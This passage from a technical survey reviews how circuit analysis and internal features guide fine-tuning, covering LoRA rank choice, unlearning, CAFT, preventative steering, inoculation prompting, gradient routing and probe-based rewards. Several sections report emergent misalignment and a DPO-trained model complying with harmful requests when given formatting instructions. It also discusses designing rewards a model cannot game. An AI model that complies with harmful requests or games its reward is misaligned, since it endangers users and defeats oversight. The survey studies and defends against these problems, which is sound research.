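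### Different circuits that do the same job

Low overlap is less worrying if the circuits are interchangeable. Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model read a random list of words, then saw the start of the list again and had to continue it. The team changed only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixture. For each of these five conditions in each model, they ran ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, on three separate datasets, producing 75 circuits in total.

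The connections that seemed specific to rare words were useful for copying in general. Circuits from the same condition overlapped slightly more than circuits from different ones, which could mean that the model has special machinery for rare words. The team tested this by starting with the connections common to all five conditions and adding those unique to one frequency band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 points on that band and by 73 points on the other conditions, while adding random connections raised it by only 1 point. The other models showed the same pattern to varying degrees, with gains on the other conditions 81 to 96 percent as large as the gain on the band itself.

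In the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of connections appeared in all three circuits for the same condition, but each circuit worked as well on the other datasets as on its own. Makou and colleagues conclude that a structural difference is not enough evidence of a different mechanism.

Defining the common core too strictly can exclude most of what makes the circuit work. In the largest model, the connections present in all five conditions recovered only 14 percent of the full circuit's accuracy. In the four larger models, connections present in at least three of the five recovered 99 percent or more.

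Ablating any one of the 75 circuits reduced copying accuracy to zero or nearly zero, so in this case it did not matter much which circuit the search had found. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to remove a behaviour, but copying may be an unusually favourable task. It relies on the well-understood induction circuit, and it was the only task on which Rai, Geva and Yao found that every pair of variants transferred both ways. Changing the frequency of words is also a milder test than changing the grammar.

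Overlap is a poor guide to circuit transfer in the larger models too. In the study by Rai, Geva and Yao, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs of variants that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way. A developer should therefore test a circuit on new prompts from the same task instead of relying on overlap.

Only Rai, Geva and Yao tested models with more than 4 billion parameters, and none of these studies went beyond 8 billion. It is unclear what happens in larger models. Méloux and colleagues found that circuits were less stable in Llama 3.2 1B than in GPT-2 small. In the Pythia models, the share of a circuit's connections common to all five conditions fell from 74 percent in the smallest to 27 percent in the largest, but the connections unique to one condition became more interchangeable.

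### Evidence for more stable circuits

Some circuits are much more stable from one example to the next. In Gemma 2 2B, the component circuits that Li and Subramani found with EAP-IG had 91 to 100 percent reuse on every task. But these circuits contained most of the model's 26 MLP blocks, so they could not differ much. Their average specificity gap was also about zero.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) uses random subsamples of the dataset to guarantee that its decisions to include components will not change under a limited number of edits to that dataset. The guarantee does not cover larger changes, such as replacing most of the prompts with a new template, or a different search method. It also does not show that the circuit is specific to its task, since other tasks may need the same components. Finally, it applies only to the weights the model had during the search, and training changes those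 weights.

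## Using a circuit to choose which weights to train

The most direct way to test whether circuits can guide training is to find a circuit, train only or mainly its weights, and compare the result with ordinary fine-tuning. Several groups have done this with language models of up to 30 billion parameters. Most report gains, but not all checked whether training the same number of other weights would have worked as well.

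### Locating a fact and editing it

Doubts about this approach go back to work on editing single facts. Causal tracing tries to find where a model stores a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. It adds noise to the words "Eiffel Tower" and then restores the clean activation at one layer. If the right answer returns, that layer seems to carry the fact. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layers where causal tracing located a fact did not predict the layers where editing it worked best.

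The residual stream may explain why. Tracing is used to find the parts that supply the old answer, but an edit only has to add enough of a new answer to the stream to outweigh the old one, and many layers can do that.

Phillip Guo and colleagues replied with a study of unlearning, training a model to lose particular knowledge. They argued that the method used to locate a fact matters, because a part of the model can have a large effect on the answer just by passing it on. When they trained only the MLP blocks that look up the fact, the unlearning withstood rephrased questions and attempts to reteach the fact better.

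Chen and colleagues later compared localised unlearning with a random control. In one experiment, the model had to unlearn the answers to biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and in another, how to complete repeated sequences. In both, it also had to keep its accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

| Accuracy after training | All weights | Random components | Circuit components |
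|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (lower is better) | 31.5% | 28.4% | 26.4% |
| OpenBookQA, after unlearning biology | 46.7% | 44.1% | 45.7% |
| Repeated sequences (lower is better) | 12.7% | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| OpenBookQA, after unlearning sequences | 32.4% | 35.9% | 36.7% |

On biology, training the circuit brought the model closest to the 25 percent expected from guessing, but on repeated sequences it was hardly better than training the random set. Chen and colleagues say this is because factual tasks rely more on MLP blocks, whose role changes less during training, so a circuit found beforehand becomes less outdated. Even on biology, the advantage over random components was only 2 points, and a low score can also mean that the knowledge is still in the model but hidden.

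Whole circuits can also explain a model well without being a good guide to changing it. *CircuitKIT* removed 30 percent of the heads and MLP blocks from Llama 3.2 3B, using ten rankings to decide which to keep. Rankings with higher patching faithfulness tended to preserve less accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions (rank correlation −0.78). This result covers only one model and one task, but it suggests that a high faithfulness score is a poor reason to expect a circuit to be useful.

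### More capacity for the layers that change

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, used circuits to improve low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap and popular way to fine-tune. LoRA freezes each weight matrix W and adds a small trainable correction:

W′ = W + sBA

Here s is a fixed scale, B has r columns, and A has r rows. The rank, r, determines how complicated the changes can be, with a higher rank allowing more complicated ones. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, a rank-8 correction has 32,768 trainable numbers instead of 4.2 million.

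LoRA normally gives every layer the same rank. Wang and colleagues instead gave more to the layers where the circuit changed most:

1. Fine-tune the model once in the ordinary way.
2. Use EAP-IG to find the task's circuit before and after this training, keeping 5 percent of the connections.
3. Add up the changes in connection scores for each layer, and pick the five layers with the largest totals.
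4. Go back to the original model and train it with rank 32 in those five layers and rank 8 in the others.

They tested this on Pythia 1.4B, which has 24 layers, with five kinds of mathematical problem that the model did badly at first. As a control, they gave the higher rank to five randomly chosen layers. The scores are averages over five seeds.

| Training method | Parameters trained | Addition and subtraction | Number sequences | Average of five tasks |
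|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.3% | 15.7% | 24.9% |
| LoRA, rank 16 throughout | 0.88% | 78.4% | 83.4% | 89.2% |
| Higher rank in random layers | 0.72% | 77.5% | 81.7% | 88.6% |
| Higher rank in circuit layers | 0.72% | 82.7% | 92.2% | 92.6% |
| All weights | 100% | 79.2% | 91.5% | 91.6% |

Using the circuit to choose weights beat an equally large random choice on every task, by an average of 4 points. With ranks of 64 and 32, the average advantage fell to 2 points. This is some of the best evidence that circuit analysis can improve training, because the control trained the same number of parameters.

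The method needs a finished training run before it can be used to guide a second one. The team also used the same held-out fifth of the data to find the circuits and to measure accuracy, although a choice of five layers can carry only a little information about the test questions. Choosing layers by a simpler measure, such as how far each layer's weights moved in the first run, might have worked equally well. The main experiments did not test what happened to the model's other abilities.

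Wang and colleagues partly addressed the need for a first run. For two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, they combined the circuits for the two separate operations and used the result to choose which layers to train. Accuracy was 65.5 percent, compared with 67.2 percent when they used the two-step task's own circuit and 62.3 percent when they chose layers at random. Circuits for simple skills may therefore reduce the work needed for compound ones.

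### Strengthening the parts behind correct reasoning

Most circuit searches study a single next-token prediction, but a solution to a mathematical problem runs over many tokens. In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) therefore began by finding the token where a solution goes wrong. They sampled a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, then had the model complete longer and longer beginnings of one of them. The pivotal token is the one that flips the final answer. In one problem, the model had written that 6 girls were absent, "but". Continuing with "the" led it to the right answer, while "no" led it to a wrong one.

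The second step searches for attention heads and neurons that favour the better token. It multiplies each part's activation by 1 + m, where m is a mask between 0 and 1, and adjusts the masks to minimise

−(logit of better token − logit of worse token) + λ × (sum of the masks)

The penalty λ keeps the selection small. The final stage trains only the weights of the selected parts, for up to 50 steps, to widen the same gap between the two logits.

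The table shows gains in percentage points on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark containing many versions of 100 school mathematics problems with different names and numbers. The results for the new method are averages over three seeds.

| Model | Share of parts selected | Gain, selected parts only | Gain, all parts | Gain, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.59% | 11.4 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.17% | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
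| OLMo 2 7B | 0.25% | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.44% | 4.4 | 4.2 | 5.5 |

Training only the selected parts did not improve accuracy more than training everything did. Averaged over the four models, the gains were 7.2 and 7.5 points, respectively. The comparison with LoRA is weak evidence about the choice of weights, because LoRA was trained on different data.

Finding the right token mattered much more. When Prakash and colleagues used the first token at which the two solutions differed, instead of the pivotal one, the average gain from the selected parts fell to 3.2 points. So the useful discovery was the pivotal token's position in the text, which they could find without looking inside the model.

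Training only the selected parts also did not clearly protect other abilities. With pivotal tokens, no score on four general benchmarks fell by more than 0.6 points, whether the team trained the selected parts or all of them. With the cruder choice of token, training only the selected parts did help Gemma 2 9B, which lost 0.4 points on the trivia benchmark instead of 4.0.

It is still striking that so few parts could produce the full gain. Training a random 0.17 percent might not have produced the same gain, but Prakash and colleagues did not test this. The test problems were also new versions of the same 100 templates, so the gains do not show that the models improved on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

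### Carrying a circuit over to another language

A circuit might be most useful when there are too few examples for ordinary fine-tuning. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) tested this with Circuit-Targeted Supervised Fine-Tuning. They found the attention heads that Llama 3.2 1B uses to judge whether an Indonesian sentence is positive, negative or neutral, then trained those heads on 25 to 100 examples in Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese or Minangkabau.

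Natural sentences have no obvious corrupted version, so the search compares each head with its own average activation. It follows the deviation from that average through the model and scores the head by

R = β(correct label) − average of β(other labels)

where β is the deviation's contribution to a label's logit. The search starts at the output, selects the highest-scoring heads, and then looks for earlier heads that feed into them. It ended with an average of 63 of the model's 512 heads. The training updated these heads and the model's normalisation weights, about 2.4 percent of all parameters.

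As controls, the team trained equal numbers of heads outside the circuit. The table gives accuracy averaged over four seeds and the different amounts of training data.

| What the team trained | Sentiment, new languages | Sentiment, Indonesian | Emotion, Indonesian | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.8% | 73.5% | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Circuit heads | 54.4% | 69.5% | 40.2% | 69.3% |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 53.6% | 70.3% | 36.1% | 64.3% |
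| Heads with the lowest scores | 53.2% | 69.7% | 32.9% | 69.2% |
| Heads with scores near zero | 50.5% | 65.5% | 39.4% | 58.7% |
| LoRA | 50.3% | 73.0% | 41.1% | 48.5% |
| All weights | 55.3% | 62.4% | 6.1% | 12.2% |

Training random heads worked almost as well for the new languages as training the circuit, although the random heads mattered far less to the original skill. Ablating the circuit removed 53 percent of the model's accuracy on Indonesian sentiment, while ablating the random heads removed 14 percent. In Llama 3.2 3B, the losses were 54 and 4 percent, yet training either set gave 58.7 percent accuracy in the new languages.

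Nur'aini and colleagues suggest that training can either change an existing mechanism or use spare capacity elsewhere in the model. This would explain why strong evidence that a circuit produces a behaviour is of so little help in predicting where the model can learn a new version of it.

The circuit preserved emotion classification better, by about 4 points in the smaller model and 3 in the larger. On topic classification it was 5 points ahead of random heads in the smaller model but 2 points behind in the larger. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence implies another, the non-circuit heads in Qwen2.5 0.5B did slightly better than the circuit in both the new languages and English.

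Full fine-tuning caused severe damage, but every method used the same learning rate, which may have been too high for training all the weights. The results are therefore stronger evidence for training a small part of the model than for training the circuit in particular.

### When training moves the circuit

A circuit found before training may also omit weights that the model will need later. Earlier studies reported that fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing circuits, and Prakash and colleagues built their method on that idea. Wang and colleagues point out that those studies often used tasks the model could already do. On their own mathematical tasks, where the model began with low accuracy, training added and removed many connections. The connections changed two to three times as fast as the parts they joined.

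Chen and colleagues measured this movement in Mistral 7B by adding up how much every connection's effect changed:

distance = sum of |effect after − effect before|

For completing repeated sequences, a task that relied mainly on attention, the distance was 1.65 × 10⁻⁵ for the attention parts and 0.84 × 10⁻⁵ for the MLP parts. For a factual task, the distances were 1.20 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.41 × 10⁻⁵, respectively. Circuits moved less when the model was already good at the task.

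This movement may explain why training the 800 components in Chen and colleagues' arithmetic circuit worked no better than training 800 random ones. To check, they fine-tuned the whole model, found the circuit in the fine-tuned model, and then trained only those components in the original model. This time, training the circuit gave a substantial advantage. This suggests that some sets of weights are better to train than others, but that a circuit found before fine-tuning includes too few of the right weights.

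Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, tried to predict the later set without completing the training. They first measured the mismatch on four tasks in Mistral 7B. The 50 most important weight matrices before fine-tuning included only 18 to 26 percent of the 50 most important afterwards. This overlap is far more than chance would produce with over 2,000 matrices to choose from, but a developer relying on the earlier set would still miss about three quarters of the later one.

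Their method begins with a tiny trial run, which uses 1 percent of the data and 1 percent of the normal learning rate. This gives a small change in the weights, Δθ, that points in the direction training will probably take. The method then estimates how important a part will be further along that direction:

E(after) ≈ E(θ) + ½[S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

Here E is the part's attribution score, θ is the current weights, S is the gradient of E with respect to θ, and K is the number of times to extend the small change.

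Suppose a model has one weight, w, and a part's score is w². The weight is now 1, the trial run raises it by 0.1, and K is 10, so the method predicts the score at w = 2. The slope of the score is 2 at the start and 4 at the end, for an average of 3. The predicted score is 1 + 3 × 1 = 4, which matches the true score of 2². Using only the starting slope would give 3. A real model's weights do not move in a straight line, so the prediction is less accurate.

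In Mistral 7B, the predictions raised the overlap with the later top 50 to only 28 to 36 percent, but the improvement in training was much larger. The next table shows accuracy when the team updated the highest-ranked 20 percent of individual weights, which the paper calls neurons.

| Weights trained | Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| All | 69.3% | 15.7% |
| Random | 88.3% | 43.8% |
| Ranked before training | 87.5% | 55.8% |
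| Ranked after the trial run | 92.8% | 87.2% |
| Ranked by prediction | 98.5% | 98.8% |

The ranking made before training beat a random choice on arithmetic but not on logic. The prediction did best on both, and on harder arithmetic in LLaMA 2 13B and Qwen3 30B. On Mistral 7B, the team tried varying LoRA ranks instead of freezing individual weights. Arithmetic scores were 76.4 percent with random ranks, 99.6 percent with the trial run and 100 percent with the full prediction, so most of the benefit came from the trial run, which is simple to carry out.

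Several details make these results less convincing. On the arithmetic questions, which had seven options, training all the weights did little better than guessing, which suggests that the settings did not suit full fine-tuning. The team chose the range of K for each task by looking at a model that had already finished training, although the method is meant to avoid needing one. The paper also gives its score on language understanding as 86.31 percent in one place and 96.31 percent in another.

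The formula raises a deeper doubt about whether the existing circuit guided the training at all. E(θ), which measures a part's importance in the current model, was at least ten times smaller than the term for predicted change, even for the highest-ranked parts. Chen, Zhu and Wang are therefore selecting weights almost entirely by predicted change.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) addresses unstable circuits by training the model so that a compact circuit becomes sufficient for a behaviour, instead of searching for a circuit in the structure left by earlier training.

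### The comparison that would settle it

To show that a result is due to the circuit, an experiment needs to compare training on at least three sets of weights: those in the circuit, an equal number chosen at random, and an equal number with the largest gradients. All three sets need the same mix of attention and MLP weights, since the two kinds may learn differently. The training should be identical except that each set needs its own well-chosen learning rate. Each set also needs to be trained with several seeds, with the random set redrawn for each seed.

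The gradient control matters because a circuit's ranking may be useful only for the gradients that went into it. Suppose part of a model computes y = Wx on one token, and L is the training loss. Then

size of the gradient for W = |∂L/∂y| × |x|

attribution score of y = (y′ − y) · ∂L/∂y

where y′ is the activation on another prompt. Both contain ∂L/∂y. Attribution often uses a different output measure from the training loss, but the two rankings can still have much in common. If large gradients pick equally good weights, there is no need for corrupted prompts, ablations or a circuit.

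*CircuitKIT* came closest to running this comparison. It trained 30 percent of the weights in Llama 3.2 3B on 500 BoolQ questions, choosing them from several kinds of circuit, at random, or by a standard gradient-based score. The best circuit reached 69.7 percent accuracy, the gradient-based score 69.0 percent, and the random sets 66 to 67 percent. The test had only 300 questions, so the best circuit's lead over its random control was nine answers. Across 16 combinations of model and selection method, the chosen weights scored an average of 0.1 points lower than random ones.

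Training only 30 percent of the weights helped protect the model's general ability to predict text. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 11.05 before training. It rose to between 11.6 and 14.1 when 30 percent of the weights were trained, and to between 14.2 and 22.0 when all of them were. Choosing the weights at random protected this ability about as well as using a circuit to choose them.

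The studies compare as follows. The last column gives the circuit's advantage over random weights on the task being trained.

| Study | Random control of equal size | Gradient control | Seeds | Advantage over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | yes, by layer | no | 5 | 2 to 4 points |
| Prakash and colleagues | no | no | 3 | not measured |
| Nur'aini and colleagues | yes, by head | no | 4 | 0 to 1 point |
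| Chen and colleagues | yes, by component | partly | 5 | none of substance on arithmetic |
| Chen, Zhu and Wang, ranking before training | yes, by weight | partly | not given | 12 points on arithmetic, −1 on logic |
| *CircuitKIT* | yes, by weight | yes | 1 | −0.1 points on average |

"Partly" means the study included gradient-based methods but did not run them as a third condition in this comparison. No study combined both controls with several seeds. Of the two clearest successes, circuit-aware LoRA used a circuit from a finished training run, and Chen, Zhu and Wang's prediction relied mostly on the direction of training.

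Other work suggests that the choice of weights can matter even when their causal role is unknown. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) selected 10,000 of about 20 million LoRA parameters by their gradients and compared them with random selections, in models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The choice made the most difference in reinforcement learning. The paper calls each selection a circuit, although its method ranks parameters without tracing how they work together. Selections from separate samples of the data overlapped by 95 percent, so they were far more repeatable than the circuits that Méloux and colleagues resampled.

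*Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) used attribution to choose heads and MLP blocks in image models before training, then updated only those. On a benchmark of varied vision tasks, this was the most accurate of seven fine-tuning methods at every shared checkpoint up to 35 epochs, or passes through the data. On six of the tasks, no other method did better between 10 and 35 epochs, even with the same number of trainable parameters. The most efficient of the other methods needed 1.1 to 3.6 times as much computation to reach the same accuracy.

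## Using internal features to change what a model learns

A developer can also change the training signal instead of choosing which weights to train. These methods use a feature or direction that represents a trait such as flattery or malice, and most do not require identifying a circuit.

### Judging the features in a classifier

The earliest of these methods, SHIFT, did begin with a circuit. CircuitLasso later matched it at predicting professions from biographies. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which introduced SHIFT, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia 70M to tell professors from nurses, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They found the influential SAE features by attribution and judged each one's relevance by the texts that activated it and the words it promoted. As in the CircuitLasso test, they then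 set the irrelevant features to zero and trained the classifier further.

The circuit had 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. The table shows results on new biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50 percent means the classifier ignores gender.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
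|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then trained further | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT did almost as well as training on balanced data, so a developer who has balanced data doesn't need it. It is useful when the developer has no examples that separate the two signals.

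People judged the features one at a time, without using the connections in the circuit. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) got a similar benefit in Gemma 2 2B from the SAE features of a single layer, with a language model as the judge. Skipping the judge made only a modest difference, as SAEs that scored well with it generally scored well without it (correlation 0.81).

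### Removing a direction during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the idea to the language model itself. One problem it addresses is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had found that a model fine-tuned to write code with hidden security flaws also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. CAFT tries to let the model learn the narrow task without the broader change:

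1. Find candidate directions in the model's activations, such as SAE features or principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary most.
2. Have a person interpret the candidates and pick those that stand for the unwanted concept.
3. During fine-tuning, remove each chosen direction from the activations.
4. After training, stop removing it and run the model normally.

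If v is the chosen direction, with length 1, the third step replaces an activation h with

h′ = h − (h · v)v

For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). Later layers receive nothing along v, so the gradient along v at that point is zero, and the model has to fit the training data in some way other than writing more of the concept there. When the developer stops removing v, whatever the original model represented along v comes back, but the newly learned behaviour should not depend on it.

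*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) highlights two results from the original work on CAFT. Removing the leading principal components without interpreting them first eliminated the misalignment but also destroyed performance on the intended task, so the interpretation step is essential. However, adding 100 benign answers to the training data worked as well as CAFT, so CAFT is mainly useful when a developer cannot change the data.

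Removing a feature during training can eliminate a behaviour that persists when the feature is removed only from the finished model. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) studied a model that had learned to produce what its training data warned against. Setting several related SAE features to zero while the model generated text left the behaviour at 88 percent. Fine-tuning the model with those features held at zero reduced it to 0 percent, with a modest loss of coding ability. The drop to 0 percent reflects the further training as well as the ablation, so it does not measure the effect of the features alone.

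Another objection to CAFT is that it removes the concept even where the model has a good use for it. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, instead try to stop the model from relying on the concept more than it already did. Their method, GRASP, fine-tunes the model once with LoRA and finds the strongest single pattern in each matrix's update, which reads from one direction, v, and writes to another, u. It then discards that training and starts again, removing the same pattern from every gradient g:

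g′ = g − (uᵀgv) uvᵀ

If u and v both point along the first coordinate, this sets one entry of the gradient matrix to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The corresponding weight keeps its original value.

GRASP needs no label for the concept. It assumes that the unwanted trait is similar across training examples and unlikely under the original model, while the task varies. Under this assumption, the trait dominates the update. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code, GRASP removed all the measured misalignment and kept 98 percent of the fine-tuned model's task performance. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, it cut misalignment to about a fifth. But if a task is simple and uniform, the task itself could dominate the update.

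### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Preventative steering does the opposite of CAFT and adds the unwanted direction. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed it in 2025 together with persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. To get a vector for "evil", a developer has the model answer the same questions under an evil system prompt and a helpful one, and subtracts the average activations:

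e = average(h under the evil prompt) − average(h under the helpful prompt)

During fine-tuning, the developer adds a multiple of this vector to the activations at one layer:

h′ = h + αe

Adding the vector makes the model act more evil before it has learned anything. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the model then no longer has to shift in that direction to fit the data. After training, the developer stops adding the vector.

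Chen and colleagues tried the more obvious approach of penalising the model for moving along e, but the model learned to represent the trait along other directions.

Inoculation prompting has the same aim but works through the system prompt. The developer adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training and removes it afterwards. This requires no access to the model's activations, so it is a natural baseline for steering. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained this way on insecure code very rarely misbehaved by default. But they had still learned the trait. The prompt "You are evil" brought it back fairly easily, and even "You write insecure code" did so to some extent.

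*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) compares the two methods with simpler defences. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on four datasets, one of insecure code and three of subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. The defences included a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions (a KL penalty) and mixing in 5 percent benign examples. The team chose these examples either at random or by how much worse several deliberately misaligned models predicted them than an aligned model did.

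The table averages the results over the four datasets. A good defence has a low figure in the first column. The second column shows how often the model gave the kind of harmful answer it was trained on. A high figure there is good because it means the defence let the model learn the narrow task.

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Harmful answers in the trained subject |
|---|---|---|
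| None | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% |
| Random benign data | 2.2% | 35.5% |
| Selected benign data | 1.0% | 36.3% |

Steering prevented misalignment best, but it also blocked much of the narrow learning. Selected benign data was nearly as effective and didn't block much of that learning. Each result comes from one training run, so the difference between 0.8 and 1.0 percent means little. But steering produced fewer incoherent general answers, about 4 percent compared with 13 percent for the selected data.

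Steering did not harm learning on the harmless supervised tasks. When Kaczér and colleagues changed the meanings of the arithmetic operators, the steered model learned the new rules about as well as an ordinary one, while the model with the KL penalty learned almost nothing. In reinforcement learning, however, steering kept the model from improving. Ordinary training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66 to 91 percent. With the evil vector added, accuracy stayed at 66 percent at a low strength and fell to 38 percent at a higher one, probably because the model learns from its own answers, which the vector makes worse. With either inoculation prompting or random benign data, accuracy reached at least 91 percent.

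### Deciding in advance where a capability goes

Gradient routing avoids the problem of finding a capability inside a model by choosing its location before training. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let chosen examples update only a chosen part of the network. The whole network still runs on every example, but on the backward pass a mask blocks the gradient elsewhere:

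x = mask × a + (1 − mask) × stop(a)

Here a is a layer's activation, and stop(a) has the same value but passes no gradient back. The part learns from the example when the mask is 1 but not when it is 0. After training, the developer can delete the part that holds the unwanted capability and briefly fine-tune the rest to repair the damage.

Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories about forests and trees. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, routing removed more of this ability than filtering out the labelled stories and training from scratch. They attribute this to "absorption": once the chosen part of the model has useful features for forests, the model also uses them on unlabelled forest stories, so other parts are less likely to learn them. When every forest story was labelled, the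 model trained on filtered data was the hardest to reteach. Routing also lowered performance on the other stories, and lowered it further as the team routed more data.

The team then trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model and routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. They deleted those neurons, repaired the model, and retrained it on two virology texts to see how easily the knowledge came back. Its loss on virology was still 0.182 higher than before, and its loss on general text was 0.032 higher. Leaving the 20 words out of the test hardly changed the virology figure, so the effect extended beyond the words themselves.

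Gradient routing requires no interpretability work beforehand, but the developer has to choose which data will update which part of the network before the capability forms. It therefore can't fix a problem discovered in a finished model.

### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

A direction can also help a developer find the examples that taught a behaviour. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, published in April 2026, investigated a fault in OLMo 2 7B. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused certain harmful requests. It then underwent direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred of two answers more likely relative to the rejected one. Afterwards, it complied with many of the same requests if they included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

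The method compares two differences in activations, both measured in the model before DPO:

b = average of (activation on the new answer − activation on the old answer)

d = activation on the preferred answer − activation on the rejected answer

The vector b describes how the behaviour changed over 150 harmful prompts, and each training example has its own vector d. The examples whose d points most nearly in the same direction as b are suspected of causing the change. To check b, Goodfire added it to the earlier model's activations, and the model began to comply with harmful requests, but only when they included a formatting instruction.

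The highest-ranked examples were mostly harmful requests where the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 examples and repeating DPO reduced the harmful behaviour by 63 percent. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the highest-ranked examples reduced it by 78 percent, but slightly lowered performance on school mathematics. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and removing the data from the four that the ranking identified as worst reduced the behaviour by 84 percent.

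With 30,000 examples removed, the probe did better than both a language model that judged each example's toxicity and a gradient-based estimate of each example's influence, but it did worse than both for the smallest removal. The probe's main advantage was cost. Scoring the whole dataset took about $30 of computing, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the judge. *Concept Influence* (2026) likewise found that simple probe methods could compete with a fuller estimate of influence while running 20 times faster.

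This success may depend heavily on the choice of behaviour. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on a sample of about 25,000 examples and tried to remove seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with probes, a language-model judge and gradient methods, then trained again without the top 10 or 25 percent. Removing the top-ranked examples clearly worked better than removing random ones only for refusal. Fewer than 0.2 percent of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10 percent did not make the model use such phrases less.

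Training on coding problems alone produced most of the same behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model already had a general assistant persona before fine-tuning, and that almost any chat data brings it out. If so, no small set of examples is responsible for the behaviours. They used a simplified version of the full training process, but Goodfire's result is consistent with their explanation because it also concerned refusal.

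Rosser and Lee also tested the methods on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 benign ones, where they knew the source of the misalignment. Each method removed 6,000 examples.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | 18.7% |
| Random | 13.9% |
| Chosen by gradients | 12.2% |
| Chosen by change in activations | 6.1% |
| Chosen by a probe | 2.7% |
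| Chosen by a language-model judge | 0.0% |

A judge that just read the text did best, so a developer who can describe the problem in words and afford to run such a judge may not need a probe.

### Rewarding a model with a probe

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer, which is expensive when someone has to look up each claim. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, also from Goodfire, used probes to supply this score and trained Gemma 3 12B to hallucinate less. They first had Gemini 2.5 Pro check claims with web search, then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict Gemini's verdicts. The method has four steps:

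1. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates whether each is false.
2. When a claim looks false, the model decides in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct it.
3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. This score, multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance, is the reward.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model.

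The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as that copy processes the new text. The model being trained therefore cannot raise its reward by changing its own activations and has to change what it writes.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58 percent. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims and 13 from corrections that resolved false claims. The other 35 came from placing the corrections in the answer as the model wrote it, which made the model more careful in the rest of the answer. The original model, with no reinforcement learning, hallucinated roughly 31 percent less when the probes monitored it and it inserted its own corrections. Much of the 58 percent reduction therefore comes from running the probes during use. Without them, the trained model would reduce hallucinations by only 10 percent.

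The model made about 63 claims per answer both before and after training, so it did not achieve this result by saying less. Scores on most standard tests barely changed, although MMLU fell by 2 points.

Computing the probe rewards cost about $3,800 for 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check every correction. A cheaper baseline is to prompt Gemma to rate its own corrections from 1 to 10. When the team used each method to choose the best of 256 corrections, the probes did nearly 15 points better. This is good evidence that Gemma's activations contain information that its ratings do not reflect. However, the comparison only covered choosing corrections, so it does not show how well training on Gemma's ratings would have worked.

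### Subtracting a concept from the reward

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give a common account of several of these methods. Post-training often maximises a reward r while penalising the model, with strength β, for moving away from its starting point. The best possible result has a simple form:

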